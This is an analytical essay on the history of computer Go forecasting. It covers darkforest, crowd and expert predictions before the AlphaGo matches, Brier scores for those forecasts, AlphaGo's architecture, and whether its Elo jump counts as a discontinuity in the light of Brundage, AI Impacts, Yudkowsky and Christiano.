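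Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu put their program darkforest on KGS on 31 August 2015. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), they trained networks to predict the next three moves instead of one. Their networks were only about two percentage points more accurate at predicting the immediate move than DeepMind's 2014 network, but their best version won 73 per cent of its games against Pachi when Pachi played 100,000 random games per move. DeepMind's network had won 11 per cent against Pachi at the same setting.

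The British 4 dan Uberdude, writing in the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), recalled that around the beginning of 2015 some Go players were sceptical about what 55 per cent accuracy meant for playing strength. Darkforest later showed that a small gain in accuracy could come with a large gain in strength. A few moves in each game matter much more than the rest, and an average over all moves hides this.

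Without search, the first version of darkforest played at about 1 kyu to 1 dan on KGS, and the third reached 3 dan. Adding MCTS raised it to 5 dan. A larger version, running on 64 graphics processors, came third in the KGS computer tournament of January 2016, behind Zen and DolBaram. It had a winning position against Zen but lost because of a time-management bug, and Tian and Zhu believed it would otherwise have taken first place.

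In a few months, two researchers had caught up with programs that other people had developed for years, but they had not surpassed them. Zen had been at 5 dan since 2011 or 2012, and darkforest won one game and lost one against a Korean 6-dan professional with four handicap stones, about what Crazy Stone had managed in 2013. Darkforest's rapid rise was a reason to shorten forecasts, but a forecaster could still have concluded from its level that the plateau remained.

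Zen19X, the experimental version of Zen that reportedly used neural networks, broke through the plateau by reaching 7 dan. Brundage counted this among the signs of rapid progress before AlphaGo's victory. But Zen19X reached that rank the day after the announcement, so the result can't have influenced earlier forecasts.

Some journalists overstated how strong Go programs were. On the morning of the announcement, the BBC had an article about Facebook getting close to top professional level, as Cook noted on the mailing list. Facebook's program, darkforest, was ranked 5 dan on KGS, at least several stones weaker than top professionals.

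### Shorter forecasts before the announcement

The clearest dated example is from 15 December 2014, when MIT Technology Review reported on Clark and Storkey's work under a headline saying that neural networks "look set to thrash the best human Go players". The next day, the American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) quoted the article's opening, which described one of the last bastions of human mastery as "about to fall".

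The headline refers to the harder of the two milestones, beating the best players, and implies that it was near, though it gives no date. It also goes well beyond the evidence, since the network played at about 4 or 5 kyu and its creators claimed only that a combined program might surpass existing ones. The magazine turned out to be right, but thirteen months later it announced AlphaGo's win as coming "a decade earlier than expected", even though it had given its own readers a much more optimistic forecast.

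Go players heard similar claims. In *Go and AI*, an undated post probably from 2015, Codexus wrote of having lately heard that computers would win "within a few years", and named deep learning as the reason. Codexus didn't identify who made the claims.

The best-informed short forecast came from Michael Bowling, a computer scientist whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker. At an AI conference in early 2015, Miles Brundage asked him how long it would be before a program played Go better than any human. Bowling said five years at most, so his best guess must have been shorter. He was right, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol a little over a year later and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017. If Brundage remembered the conversation correctly, a leading expert on game-playing programs rejected the ten-year horizon months before the Fan Hui match, and he was forecasting a harder feat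 than beating Fan Hui.

Brundage reported that Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, had described a gathering of experts about a year earlier where people generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another organisation could speed up progress in Go. This view was conditional and had no date attached, so someone at the meeting could have agreed with it while still expecting ten years of normal progress. But many forecasts left out this condition, and by then DeepMind was making just such an effort. Brundage also wrote that he and others had argued on Twitter, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic, but he didn't say what date they had thought more likely.

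All three examples come from an article that Brundage wrote in March 2016, after the Fan Hui result was public, to argue that the victory was less sudden than people believed. He complained that claims of a long wait rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls", but he had chosen his own examples too. Bowling's forecast is the most useful because it has a number, a named speaker and an approximate date, but Brundage wrote it down over a year after the conversation, and people remember remarks more easily when they come true. He knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts about the future of Go programs, although the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users a question about Go in December 2015.

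### Reactions to the Fan Hui result

After 27 January 2016, many more people described what they had expected. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected comments from AI researchers for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI. Francesca Rossi of IBM said researchers had been waiting for this result but had not expected it "so soon". Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, said "many experts were not expecting AI to crack Go in the next decade".

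Rossi gave no number, and she may have said "so soon" out of politeness about a rival company's success. Krakovna gave a figure of ten years, but she was describing other experts' views, and Google's blog post had attributed the same figure to experts the day before. She may have known their views independently or repeated what she had read. Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, two other prominent researchers whom Conn quoted, praised the result without saying when they had expected it.

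Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the Fan Hui match. He told Nature, in an article republished as Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* (2016), that players had expected computers to reach professional level eventually, but "the feeling was it was going to take another 10 years or so". This supports the claim that Go players thought professional strength in general was about ten years away. Both Manning and Fan had expected Fan to win. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, was shocked to hear that a program would challenge Lee Sedol, and assumed that its makers had no idea how strong he was. She said that she was the one who had had no idea, and now gave each side an even chance.

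People have little reason to invent admissions of this kind, since they make the speaker look less perceptive. The most detailed one comes from Anders Kierulf, a Go programmer who had expected to wait at least five years and probably ten. He had already written about Facebook and Google working on computer Go, so he can't have been assuming that it would remain a hobby for small teams. He was right that tree search would be essential, but he also thought programs would need more methods designed specifically for Go. That belief explains his long forecast, which is good evidence that at least one specialist still held the ten-year view after the papers of December 2014.

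In a mailing-list thread about AlphaGo, Ingo Althöfer, the mathematician who had polled Go players in 2012, quoted an email from almost a year earlier. In it, a colleague had been tempted to include convolutional networks in a research proposal. Althöfer had advised mentioning them only as a side topic. In the thread, he wrote that his intuition had rarely failed him in mathematics and that this was "the worst case so far". The email contains no forecast, but it shows that a well-informed follower of computer Go was still underrating neural networks in early 2015.

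Alex Irpan disagreed with most of these people. On the day after the announcement he called AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising". Since DeepMind's 2014 paper, he had thought that Go programs mainly needed a way to combine strong networks with MCTS without using too much computing time. Irpan could point to a published paper that proposed the combination, which gives his view some support. But he had not published a forecast, and people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Even someone who knew what the next step should be could not tell from that how much stronger it would make a program, or whether it would take one year or eight.

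The programmers on the mailing list were most surprised by AlphaGo's value network, which Irpan's account leaves out. In a thread called *Game Over*, Coulom congratulated the team, which included his former student Huang, and called the value network their most original idea. He didn't mention his own forecast there. Kato wrote that he had once imagined such a network but had not believed that anyone could train one in practice. "I am blown away," wrote Brian Sheppard, who had written a leading Scrabble program. He had never seen anything to give him confidence that a network's evaluation of the whole board would work inside MCTS.

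## Crowd forecasts and betting odds, December 2015 to March 2016

Most of the 2015 forecasts of a short wait, such as Bowling's five years at most, are known only from later recollections. The forecasting site Metaculus recorded one at the time. Its question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015, five weeks before DeepMind's announcement, and 131 people gave a probability before it closed on 1 March 2016.

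### The probability before the announcement

The question's headline figure of 90 per cent is the final forecast, from a month after the announcement. The earlier figure has to be read from the chart of past forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander put the forecast at 30 per cent before the news about Fan Hui and 90 per cent afterwards. Others reading the same chart have put the earlier figure nearer 20 per cent.

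Fan Hui had lost in secret ten weeks before the question opened, but his defeat did not count because it happened in 2015 and the question was about 2016. The 90 per cent was therefore a forecast that a program known to have beaten one professional would beat another by the end of the year, with a match against Lee Sedol already planned.

A chance of 20 or 30 per cent covers only a single year, so it is less pessimistic than it may look. If the chance of a first win is *p* in every year, the chance of one within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. At 30 per cent a year, a win becomes more likely than not in just under two years, and at 20 per cent in just over three. Someone who gave an even chance of a win within ten years would have put the chance for 2016 at about 7 per cent, and someone who believed in "at least" ten years should have put it close to zero. If forecasters expected the yearly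 chance to rise as programs improved, their forecasts imply an even earlier win.

The average Metaculus forecast did not match the ten-year claim, even for the easier milestone of beating a professional. The chart fits Alexander's recollection that everyone expected "a few more years" better than it fits a decade. But the crowd was small and self-selected. The 131 people include everyone who joined after the announcement, and nothing indicates that the early forecasters knew much about Go programs. People who know little about a subject also tend to give middling answers, which raises a crowd's average for an unlikely event.

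### Good Judgment Open and two superforecasters

The Lee Sedol match attracted many more forecasts. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February on a public site where people forecast for points instead of money. It drew 1,224 forecasts from 571 people, and the final figure was a 98 per cent chance that AlphaGo would win. The question closed at 01:00 UTC on 12 March, three hours before the third game. By then AlphaGo had won two games and needed only one of the remaining three, so the final figure is nearly useless as a prediction of the match.

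Before the match the crowd was much less sure. GeekWire reported in mid-February that the crowd gave AlphaGo slightly more than an even chance of winning. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the crowd's estimate was 65 per cent. Metaculus users gave 64 per cent on a similar question.

Two superforecasters, people recognised for outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, disagreed strongly with the crowd. One of them, whom other users addressed as Jean-Pierre, explained why in a comment thread on Good Judgment Open. He first gave AlphaGo a 10 per cent chance, then lowered it to 5. He argued that Fan Hui, who had won two informal games against AlphaGo, would be very lucky to win one even game in ten against Lee. He also relied on the professional Kim Myungwan, who had reviewed the October games and thought that AlphaGo timed its moves badly and misjudged how the value of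 stones changes. Kim expected a program that played mostly against itself to stop improving unless it met 9-dan professionals.

Jean-Pierre's last argument was that chess programs had taken nine years to get from their first win over an International Master to beating Kasparov. He allowed that progress in Go might be faster but thought five months "really ambitious".

A user, WJK, objected that DeepMind had chosen the date. WJK argued that if its researchers believed they had only a 5 per cent chance in March, they could have scheduled the match for April or May, and they would hardly have put up a million dollars. Jean-Pierre replied that he did not want to read too much into DeepMind's actions. WJK had the better argument, since only the researchers could test the current program. A company might still accept a likely defeat for the publicity, so the date alone could not justify a forecast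 of 65 per cent, but it was a good reason for a forecast well above 5 per cent.

On Good Judgment Open, WJK put similar questions to the other superforecaster, who gave AlphaGo an 8 per cent chance. WJK asked whether he would bet on Lee if he stood to win $2 and risked losing $3, a bet that makes money on average if AlphaGo's chance is below 40 per cent. The superforecaster called it a "no-brainer" but said he would not take it. He added that part of his 8 per cent was "playing the game", because the site was technically a game. Probabilities published on such a site may therefore differ from what forecasters believe.

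Some people later recalled that superforecasters as a group gave AlphaGo about a 20 per cent chance. These two men's forecasts are consistent with that figure but are too few to establish a group average.

### Go players and the BitBet market

Go players mostly favoured Lee. In the Life in 19x19 thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 113 people voted on the likely score.

| Predicted result | Votes |
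|---|---|
| Lee wins 5–0 | 29 |
| Lee wins 4–1 | 35 |
| Lee wins 3–2 | 16 |
| Too close to call | 10 |
| AlphaGo wins 3–2 | 5 |
| AlphaGo wins 4–1 | 12 |
| AlphaGo wins 5–0 | 6 |

Lee therefore had 80 votes and AlphaGo 23. The gap was probably wider before the match, because the poll stayed open. Uberdude had saved the results before the first game. When AlphaGo won it, Uberdude wrote that 28 people were already wrong, more than the 17 who had picked AlphaGo by any margin. At least six of AlphaGo's 23 votes must have come later, from new voters or people who changed their minds. The early votes were also weeks old by March, since the thread already had 21 posts on 30 January.

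Lee's share of the vote doesn't show how likely members thought he was to win. If everyone had thought him a 55 per cent favourite, he could have received every vote. The member CutFirstThinkLater sided with the majority but thought the two sides had similar chances, with Lee slightly ahead.

CutFirstThinkLater also argued that a close match was unlikely. The best professionals are about equally strong because they are all near the limit of human ability, but that limit doesn't apply to a program, so there was no particular reason for AlphaGo's strength to be close to Lee's. In Go, even a modest difference in strength produces a lopsided score. He would therefore have bet on AlphaGo winning 5–0.

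Regulated bookmakers seem not to have offered odds on the match. Days before it, another member asked where he could bet dollars, pounds or euros, and the replies offered only private wagers, such as Uberdude's £10 on Lee at even money. A site called BitBet took bets in bitcoin. Its odds had moved in Lee's favour by 15 February, according to GeekWire, and were about even in early March. Around then somebody bet 10 bitcoins, about $4,000, on AlphaGo.

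Even odds look strange next to a poll in which Lee had more than three times as many votes. One member called a bet on Lee very good value, but another, Solomon, warned that BitBet might not pay winners. Reviews of the site were "pretty shady", and it was reportedly suspending payouts because of an attack. Someone who thought Lee had an 80 per cent chance would expect to gain from an even-money bet only if BitBet paid more than five winners in every eight. The risk of not being paid reduced the value of a bet on either side equally, so it did not favour AlphaGo, but it kept away people who might have corrected wrong odds. CutFirstThinkLater suspected that most of BitBet's users knew nothing about Go and were trusting Google.

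### What the professionals had seen

Professionals had one good source of evidence, the five formal games from October, and most of them studied it carefully. Lee Sedol concluded that AlphaGo was slightly weaker than he was and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 (Youkyung Lee, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, Associated Press, 22 February). An earlier version of the article mistranslated him as calling AlphaGo a few levels weaker. He did not think the program had had enough time to improve, but said that in a year or two the result would be "really hard to guess".

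Other predictions appear in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Lee Sedol match schedule announced*. Kang Dongyoon, a 9-dan professional who had recently won an international title, said AlphaGo played very well but made "huge mistakes" in standard situations. He expected it to win some games but lose the match, and disagreed with people who said Lee Sedol was getting a million dollars for free. Lee Changho, also 9 dan, reasoned much as WJK had, that DeepMind must have issued the challenge because it saw a chance of winning, but he still picked Lee Sedol. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, said Lee Sedol would win easily if AlphaGo was still at its October level, but that nobody outside DeepMind knew how much it had improved.

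The same page has a rare ten-year forecast from Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. He said he had once thought that AI could never beat a human, or at least not "within 10 years". He gave ten years as a minimum, as the paper in Nature did, but he said this after the news and did not say which humans he meant. The page also combines Rémi Coulom's "maybe ten years" of March 2014 with his reaction to the Fan Hui result, which makes it look as though he still expected that wait in 2016.

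Lee had seen no new games by AlphaGo, but he became more cautious the day before the first game because Demis Hassabis explained at a press conference in Seoul how the program's two networks narrow down its search. According to The Korea Times (2016), Lee now thought AlphaGo could imitate human intuition "a little bit" and that he should be slightly nervous. *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m* (Yoon, 2016) reports that he told the same press conference he might lose a game if he made a human mistake. He still expected to win. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* quotes him as saying that AI would defeat human players some day, but "at least not for now".

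### Five months of improvement

Almost everyone agreed that the October version would have lost to Lee, but opinions differed on how much it could improve by March. In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, Kierulf wrote that the October version had sometimes copied standard patterns that did not suit the rest of the board, and he doubted that it understood the value of keeping the initiative. DeepMind could not easily correct such an error, because adding one training position to 30 million would barely change the value network.

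But DeepMind could train that network on 100 million positions, improve the simulated games and use more computers. The longer time limits would also help. Kierulf expected AlphaGo to be a "different beast" in March but still guessed that Lee would win the match, losing a game or two. The day before the match, a MetaFilter post on *AlphaGo and AI Progress* cited Miles Brundage, who had tried to estimate how much of AlphaGo's strength came from its hardware.

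Kirby, another member of the Life in 19x19 forum, tried to calculate AlphaGo's chances in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*. Some professionals had said that AlphaGo would be a frightening opponent for Lee in two years. Lee was rated 480 points above Fan Hui on GoRatings. If AlphaGo started at Fan's level and closed that gap evenly over 24 months, it would have gained 100 points in the five months since October. It would still be 380 points behind and would win about 10 per cent of games against Lee.

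Kirby knew that this calculation involved many assumptions, and its starting point was too low. AlphaGo had won eight of its ten games against Fan, counting the informal ones, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, so it had already closed half of the gap to Lee. If it needed two years to close the other half, five months of progress would leave it 190 points behind. It would then win about one game in four and have a 10 per cent chance of winning a five-game match, which is close to what the two superforecasters said. Their forecasts were reasonable on that assumption, so the main mistake was about how fast AlphaGo was improving.

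DeepMind's researchers had better information about AlphaGo's strength. In February Hassabis said that most Go players gave AlphaGo less than a 5 per cent chance of winning but did not realise how much it had improved. "It's improving while I'm talking with you," he told GeekWire. Kirby quoted David Silver as saying the team would be "very disappointed" to lose. Kirby also remembered Hassabis putting the odds at about 50–50, though he was not sure of the wording.

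Even DeepMind could not turn its measurements into a reliable forecast. Chris Maddison, the lead author of DeepMind's 2014 paper on Go, explained why in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Internal tests had given the team confidence, but a program's results against other programs, including its own earlier versions, may not carry over to people. The games against Fan were the only reference point for AlphaGo's strength against people. The researchers knew how strong it had been in October, but not how it would do against someone of Lee's strength.

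### Scoring the forecasts

Odds of *a* to *b* in favour of a result correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*), so BitBet's even odds implied a 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent, chance that AlphaGo would win. The Brier score, a common way to grade such a forecast, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. AlphaGo won the match, so BitBet scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, as any 50 per cent forecast would.

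Some forecasters estimated the chance of winning each game rather than the match. If the games are independent, a player who wins each game with probability *p* wins at least three of five with probability 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. Kirby recalled an interview in which Lee gave himself about an 80 per cent chance per game, which works out at 94 per cent for the match. According to the University of Toronto's article, professionals gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 per cent chance per game, which works out at less than 1 per cent for the match.

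| Forecaster | AlphaGo's chance of winning the match | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open crowd, 8 March | 65% | 0.12 |
| Metaculus crowd, before the match | 64% | 0.13 |
| BitBet, early March | about 50% | 0.25 |
| Second superforecaster | 8% | 0.85 |
| Lee Sedol, from 80% per game | 6% | 0.89 |
| Jean-Pierre | 5% | 0.90 |
| Professionals, from 5–10% per game | under 1% | over 0.98 |

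The professionals' figure is probably too extreme, because the formula doesn't account for the uncertainty about AlphaGo's strength in March. Nobody knew how strong it was, so a win in the first game would be a reason to expect a win in the next. Someone who thought AlphaGo had a one-in-ten chance of being far stronger than Lee, and would otherwise lose every game, would give it about a 10 per cent chance of winning any single game and the same chance of winning the match.

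One match is also weak evidence of who forecasts better in general. The crowd gave AlphaGo's win 13 times the probability that Jean-Pierre did, so the win is substantial evidence for the crowd's figure over his, but only for this match.

### Match odds and the ten-year claim

Everyone who gave odds on the match already knew that Fan Hui had lost, so the odds don't show what they had expected a year earlier. Someone could also give the computer a low chance in March 2016 and still expect a computer to win soon after. Lee, for example, was confident of winning that month but unsure about a match one or two years later. Jean-Pierre came closest to predicting a long wait. He took an interval of nine years from chess, which, counted from October 2015, would have put the defeat of a champion in 2024, although he thought it might come much sooner.

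The odds are more useful for checking which achievement people thought was far off. After January, the crowds thought AlphaGo would probably improve from Fan Hui's level to Lee Sedol's in five months. Most professionals did not, because they knew how large that gap was among human players. By February 2016, those who still backed Lee mostly spoke of this match, or of "this time", and several said openly that a program would win later.

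### After the first games

Lee lost the first game on 9 March and, according to the American Go E-Journal, said he had never imagined losing. Cho Hanseung, a 9-dan professional, judged AlphaGo to be much stronger than it had been against Fan. One person who looked up the odds for the second game found AlphaGo favoured by about 3 to 2, or 60 per cent. This was a small change from the earlier, nearly even odds, although the new odds may have come from a different site and covered one game instead of the match.

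After AlphaGo won again, forecasters became much more confident in it. Metaculus' question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* drew 73 forecasters, who gave Lee a 25 per cent chance of winning at least one. Their answers varied widely, and Metaculus showed a range of 10 to 59 per cent around that figure. If the games were independent, Lee's chance of winning each one was about 9 per cent, roughly the chance that professionals had given AlphaGo before the match.

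Lee lost the third game and won the fourth, on 13 March. The 25 per cent forecast scores 0.56, worse than a 50 per cent forecast would, but events with a 25 per cent chance should happen one time in four. AlphaGo won the fifth game after 280 moves. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) called the result a milestone reached "a decade earlier than many predicted". A week earlier, the Good Judgment Open crowd had given it a 65 per cent chance.

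## How large AlphaGo's jump was

Google was comparing AlphaGo with people's predictions when it called the win over Lee Sedol a decade early. We can also compare AlphaGo with earlier programs. Silver and colleagues rated it and the best of those programs on one Elo scale in their Nature paper. Dividing AlphaGo's lead by the rate at which programs had been improving gives the size of the jump in years, which is between four and eleven on most reasonable assumptions.

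### What the networks added to the search

AlphaGo uses MCTS, as Crazy Stone and Zen did, but its neural networks change two of the four steps.

The first change is to selection. The UCT rule gives all rarely tried moves the same bonus, while AlphaGo gives a larger one to moves that a strong player would probably choose. For each legal move the policy network produces a probability *P*, and the program selects the move with the highest value of

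*w*/*n* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where the other letters mean the same as in UCT. Suppose a program has won four of the six simulated games that began with move A and one of the two that began with B, out of ten games in all. If the policy network gives A a probability of 0.2 and B one of 0.5, then with *c* = 1 A scores 0.67 + 0.09 = 0.76 and B scores 0.50 + 0.53 = 1.03, so the next game begins with B. Moves with a probability near zero get few games or none, which leaves more time for the others.

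The second change is to how the program judges a new position. Older programs played one quick game from the position and recorded who won. AlphaGo also plays a quick game, but averages the result with the value network's estimate. If the network estimates a 70 per cent chance that Black wins and Black loses the quick game, the position counts as 0.35 of a win for Black. The moves in these games come from a much simpler predictor than the policy network. It matches human experts' moves only 24 per cent of the time, but takes two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths for the policy network.

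DeepMind's researchers trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million moves from human games until it predicted 57 per cent of them. Silver and Hassabis gave the previous record as 44 per cent, but that was the best figure from other research groups. DeepMind's own 2014 network had already reached 55 per cent, so the new network was only slightly better than the one the company had published a year earlier.

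The researchers then had versions of the network play each other and adjusted it towards the moves that won. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games but made the search weaker. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because human players consider several promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on a single best one. They kept the original for the search and used the improved one to produce games for training the value network.

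One objection on the computer-go mailing list was that good data for training an evaluation function was hard to find. A human game contains some 200 positions but only one result, and when the researchers trained a value network on whole games, it memorised the results and did badly on new positions. They solved this problem by taking one position from each of 30 million games that the program played against itself.

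Silver and colleagues also rated versions of AlphaGo with parts missing. Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs, had a rating of 1,929.

| Version of AlphaGo, on one machine | Elo rating | Difference from Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Search with simulated games, neither network | 1,457 | −472 |
| Policy network, no search | 1,517 | −412 |
| Search with both networks, no simulated games | 2,177 | +248 |
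| Search with policy network and simulated games | 2,416 | +487 |
| Search with both networks and simulated games | 2,890 | +961 |

Go programmers had expected since December 2014 that a policy network would make MCTS stronger. With only that addition, AlphaGo would have been about two amateur ranks above Crazy Stone, with roughly a 6 per cent chance of winning a game against Fan Hui. The value network, which several of those programmers had doubted anyone could build, added another two ranks. These figures may exaggerate each part's contribution, because DeepMind had tuned the program to work with all its parts.

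The table also shows that the policy network on its own was well below Crazy Stone, so Brundage was wrong to write that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs "even without MCTS". He may have been thinking of the version without simulated games, which was stronger than the older programs but still used search.

### Converting the gap into years

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against older programs, a record Silver and Hassabis rounded to one loss in 500. The distributed version, which ran on many machines and played Fan Hui, won all its games against the older programs.

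A nearly perfect score is a poor measure of a gap, since a program two ranks stronger and one five ranks stronger would both win almost every time. Handicap games are more informative. The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone even after giving it four stones. Those stones were worth three free moves, and a 77 per cent win rate corresponds to 210 Elo points, or about one more free move, so AlphaGo was about four stones stronger. The Elo ratings give a similar result, since a gap of 961 points at 230 per rank is 4.2 ranks.

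Fan Hui was rated 2,908, almost the same as the single-machine version of AlphaGo and 232 points below the distributed version, which was rated 3,140. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee Sedol at 3,739.

The table converts each version's lead over Crazy Stone into years of progress at three rates: Grace's one dan a year, the 0.71 dan a year that fits the record from 2009 to 2015, and the 0.15 dan a year that fits the plateau after 2012. The conversion assumes that a rank is worth 230 points at every level and that, without AlphaGo, programs would have kept improving at the chosen rate.

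| Version | Lead in Elo points | Lead in ranks | Years at 1.0 dan a year | Years at 0.71 | Years at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, October 2015 | 961 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 28 |
| Distributed, October 2015 | 1,211 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 35 |
| Version that played Lee, March 2016 | 1,810 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 11 | 52 |

The last column is the least believable, because it assumes that a three-year plateau would have lasted for decades. The bottom row is also less certain, because DeepMind's ratings for later versions depend partly on games between versions of AlphaGo. But the match against Lee gives a similar figure. Lee was rated about 3,390, which was 480 points above Fan. A 4–1 win corresponds to a lead of 240 points, which puts AlphaGo at about 3,630. That would make the jump 7.4 ranks instead of 7.9, though five games are a small sample.

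### The case for a large jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as progress far above what the past trend would predict, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a longer one "large". The group examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship sizes, explosives and chess programs, and found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of the trends. It chose trends that seemed likely to contain one, so discontinuities should be rarer in other trends.

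AI Impacts did not include Go among the 21 areas, so it is a mistake to cite the group as having measured AlphaGo's jump. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes an AI Impacts list of research projects that describes the jump in Go programs' Elo ratings, adjusted for hardware, as a "particularly important" case to check. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group has also not investigated a related claim about AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and shogi.

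AI Impacts' method can be applied to AlphaGo by subtracting the progress that would have happened anyway since the last data point. If that point is March 2015, the version that played Fan Hui was about five years early at Grace's rate and seven at the average rate. The version that played Lee was seven years early at Grace's rate and ten at the average rate, which is the threshold for a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts also asks whether the new point is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. AlphaGo meets this criterion because it was at least five ranks ahead, and programs had never gained more than about two ranks in a year.

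The jump looks smaller on a longer timescale. Grace estimated that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from human beginner level to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. She chose that year because AlphaGo's October 2017 version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. If the May version could beat Ke in more than 11 per cent of games, the October version would beat him more than half the time. The blog post *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, which discusses her data, still calls AlphaGo "a pretty big leap in Go ability". Both descriptions can be right, since five to eight ranks is a small part of a scale that begins at 30 kyu.

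Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI and considers AlphaGo evidence that AI abilities can jump suddenly. He argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance even though most of its technology was old and it contained "only a very small amount of innovation". In his view, a program with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs does not have 95 per cent of the final program's ability. A historian can therefore list many precursors to AlphaGo's technology without finding any that would make the graph of playing strength smooth.

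DeepMind's tests of partial versions give some support to this. Removing a single component, the value network, lowered AlphaGo by two ranks. But the version without it would have appeared on the graph as a precursor, about halfway between Crazy Stone and the complete program. The public record shows one leap partly because DeepMind published no results on Go for over a year and then announced the finished program.

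### Brundage's discounts

Brundage thought AlphaGo was impressive but argued that its advantage over Crazy Stone overstated how much the methods had improved. He wanted to adjust the comparison for hardware, training data and effort.

AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than its rivals. He could find no rival that used more than about 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), and only Facebook's darkforest definitely used graphics processors (GPUs). DeepMind's ratings, measured with two seconds of thinking time per move, show how AlphaGo's strength depended on the number of CPUs and GPUs.

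| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Brundage pointed out that the smallest version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the experimental Zen19X. He is right about that version, which led Crazy Stone by 252 points, or just over one rank. But it is an unusual case, because adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, while each further doubling added only about 60. This may be because the two networks had to share a single GPU. With two GPUs and not many more CPUs than its rivals, AlphaGo was already 3.5 ranks ahead of Crazy Stone.

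We can also estimate how strong Crazy Stone would have been on AlphaGo's computers. Going from 36 CPUs to the 1,202 used against Fan Hui is about five doublings. Hearn's figure from 2008 is that a program with twice the computing power wins 63 per cent of games against itself, which makes each doubling worth 92 points. Crazy Stone would have gained about 460 points, cutting AlphaGo's lead from 5.3 ranks to 3.3. This probably overstates Crazy Stone's gain, since extra speed tends to help less as a program gets faster. The estimate leaves out AlphaGo's GPUs, but Crazy Stone had no use for them, and being able to benefit from GPUs was part of what the neural networks added.

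The case for adjusting for data is weaker. Brundage thought DeepMind's large collection of KGS games might have given it an advantage, but he had not checked what other programs used. Clark and Storkey had trained on 14.7 million positions in 2014, about half as many as AlphaGo's 30 million. Brundage also wrote that nobody could tell how much AlphaGo depended on human games until DeepMind tried to train it without them. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Human games were therefore not essential in the long run, though the 2015 program used them.

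The adjustment for effort is the most defensible. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, including computer Go specialists such as David Silver and Aja Huang, while Facebook's program had one or two. Nobody has a reliable way to convert extra researchers into ranks, but a team of that size could try many more ideas in a year than one programmer.

Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage also extended the trend in the hardware ratings from two seconds per move to about five minutes. He found that extra computing alone might be enough to reach Lee's level, which he put at around 3,500. Five minutes is a little over seven doublings of two seconds, which at 60 points each would raise the largest version from 3,168 to about 3,600. Two hours per player allows closer to one minute per move, which would give a rating of about 3,460, slightly above Lee's GoRatings figure of about 3,390.

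Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning, which was a better forecast than most professionals made. His calculation assumed that extra computing would remain as useful at higher levels, which he knew might be wrong. The match didn't test this assumption, because DeepMind had also improved the program and moved it to chips Google had designed.

He thought the same ratings suggested that human players occupy a fairly narrow range of possible skill, because changing the hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He also thought that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, faster computers might have let the same methods go from amateur to superhuman level in one jump, and that if it had started 10 or 20 years earlier, it would probably not have reached superhuman level at all.

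### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the cause

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to advance more smoothly than Yudkowsky does, argued similarly in a written discussion with him in September 2021 that rapid progress in Go was possible because so few people had invested in getting computers to play it better. He thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He also asked whether a graph of chess programs' strength would show a noticeable jump when they began using neural networks to evaluate positions.

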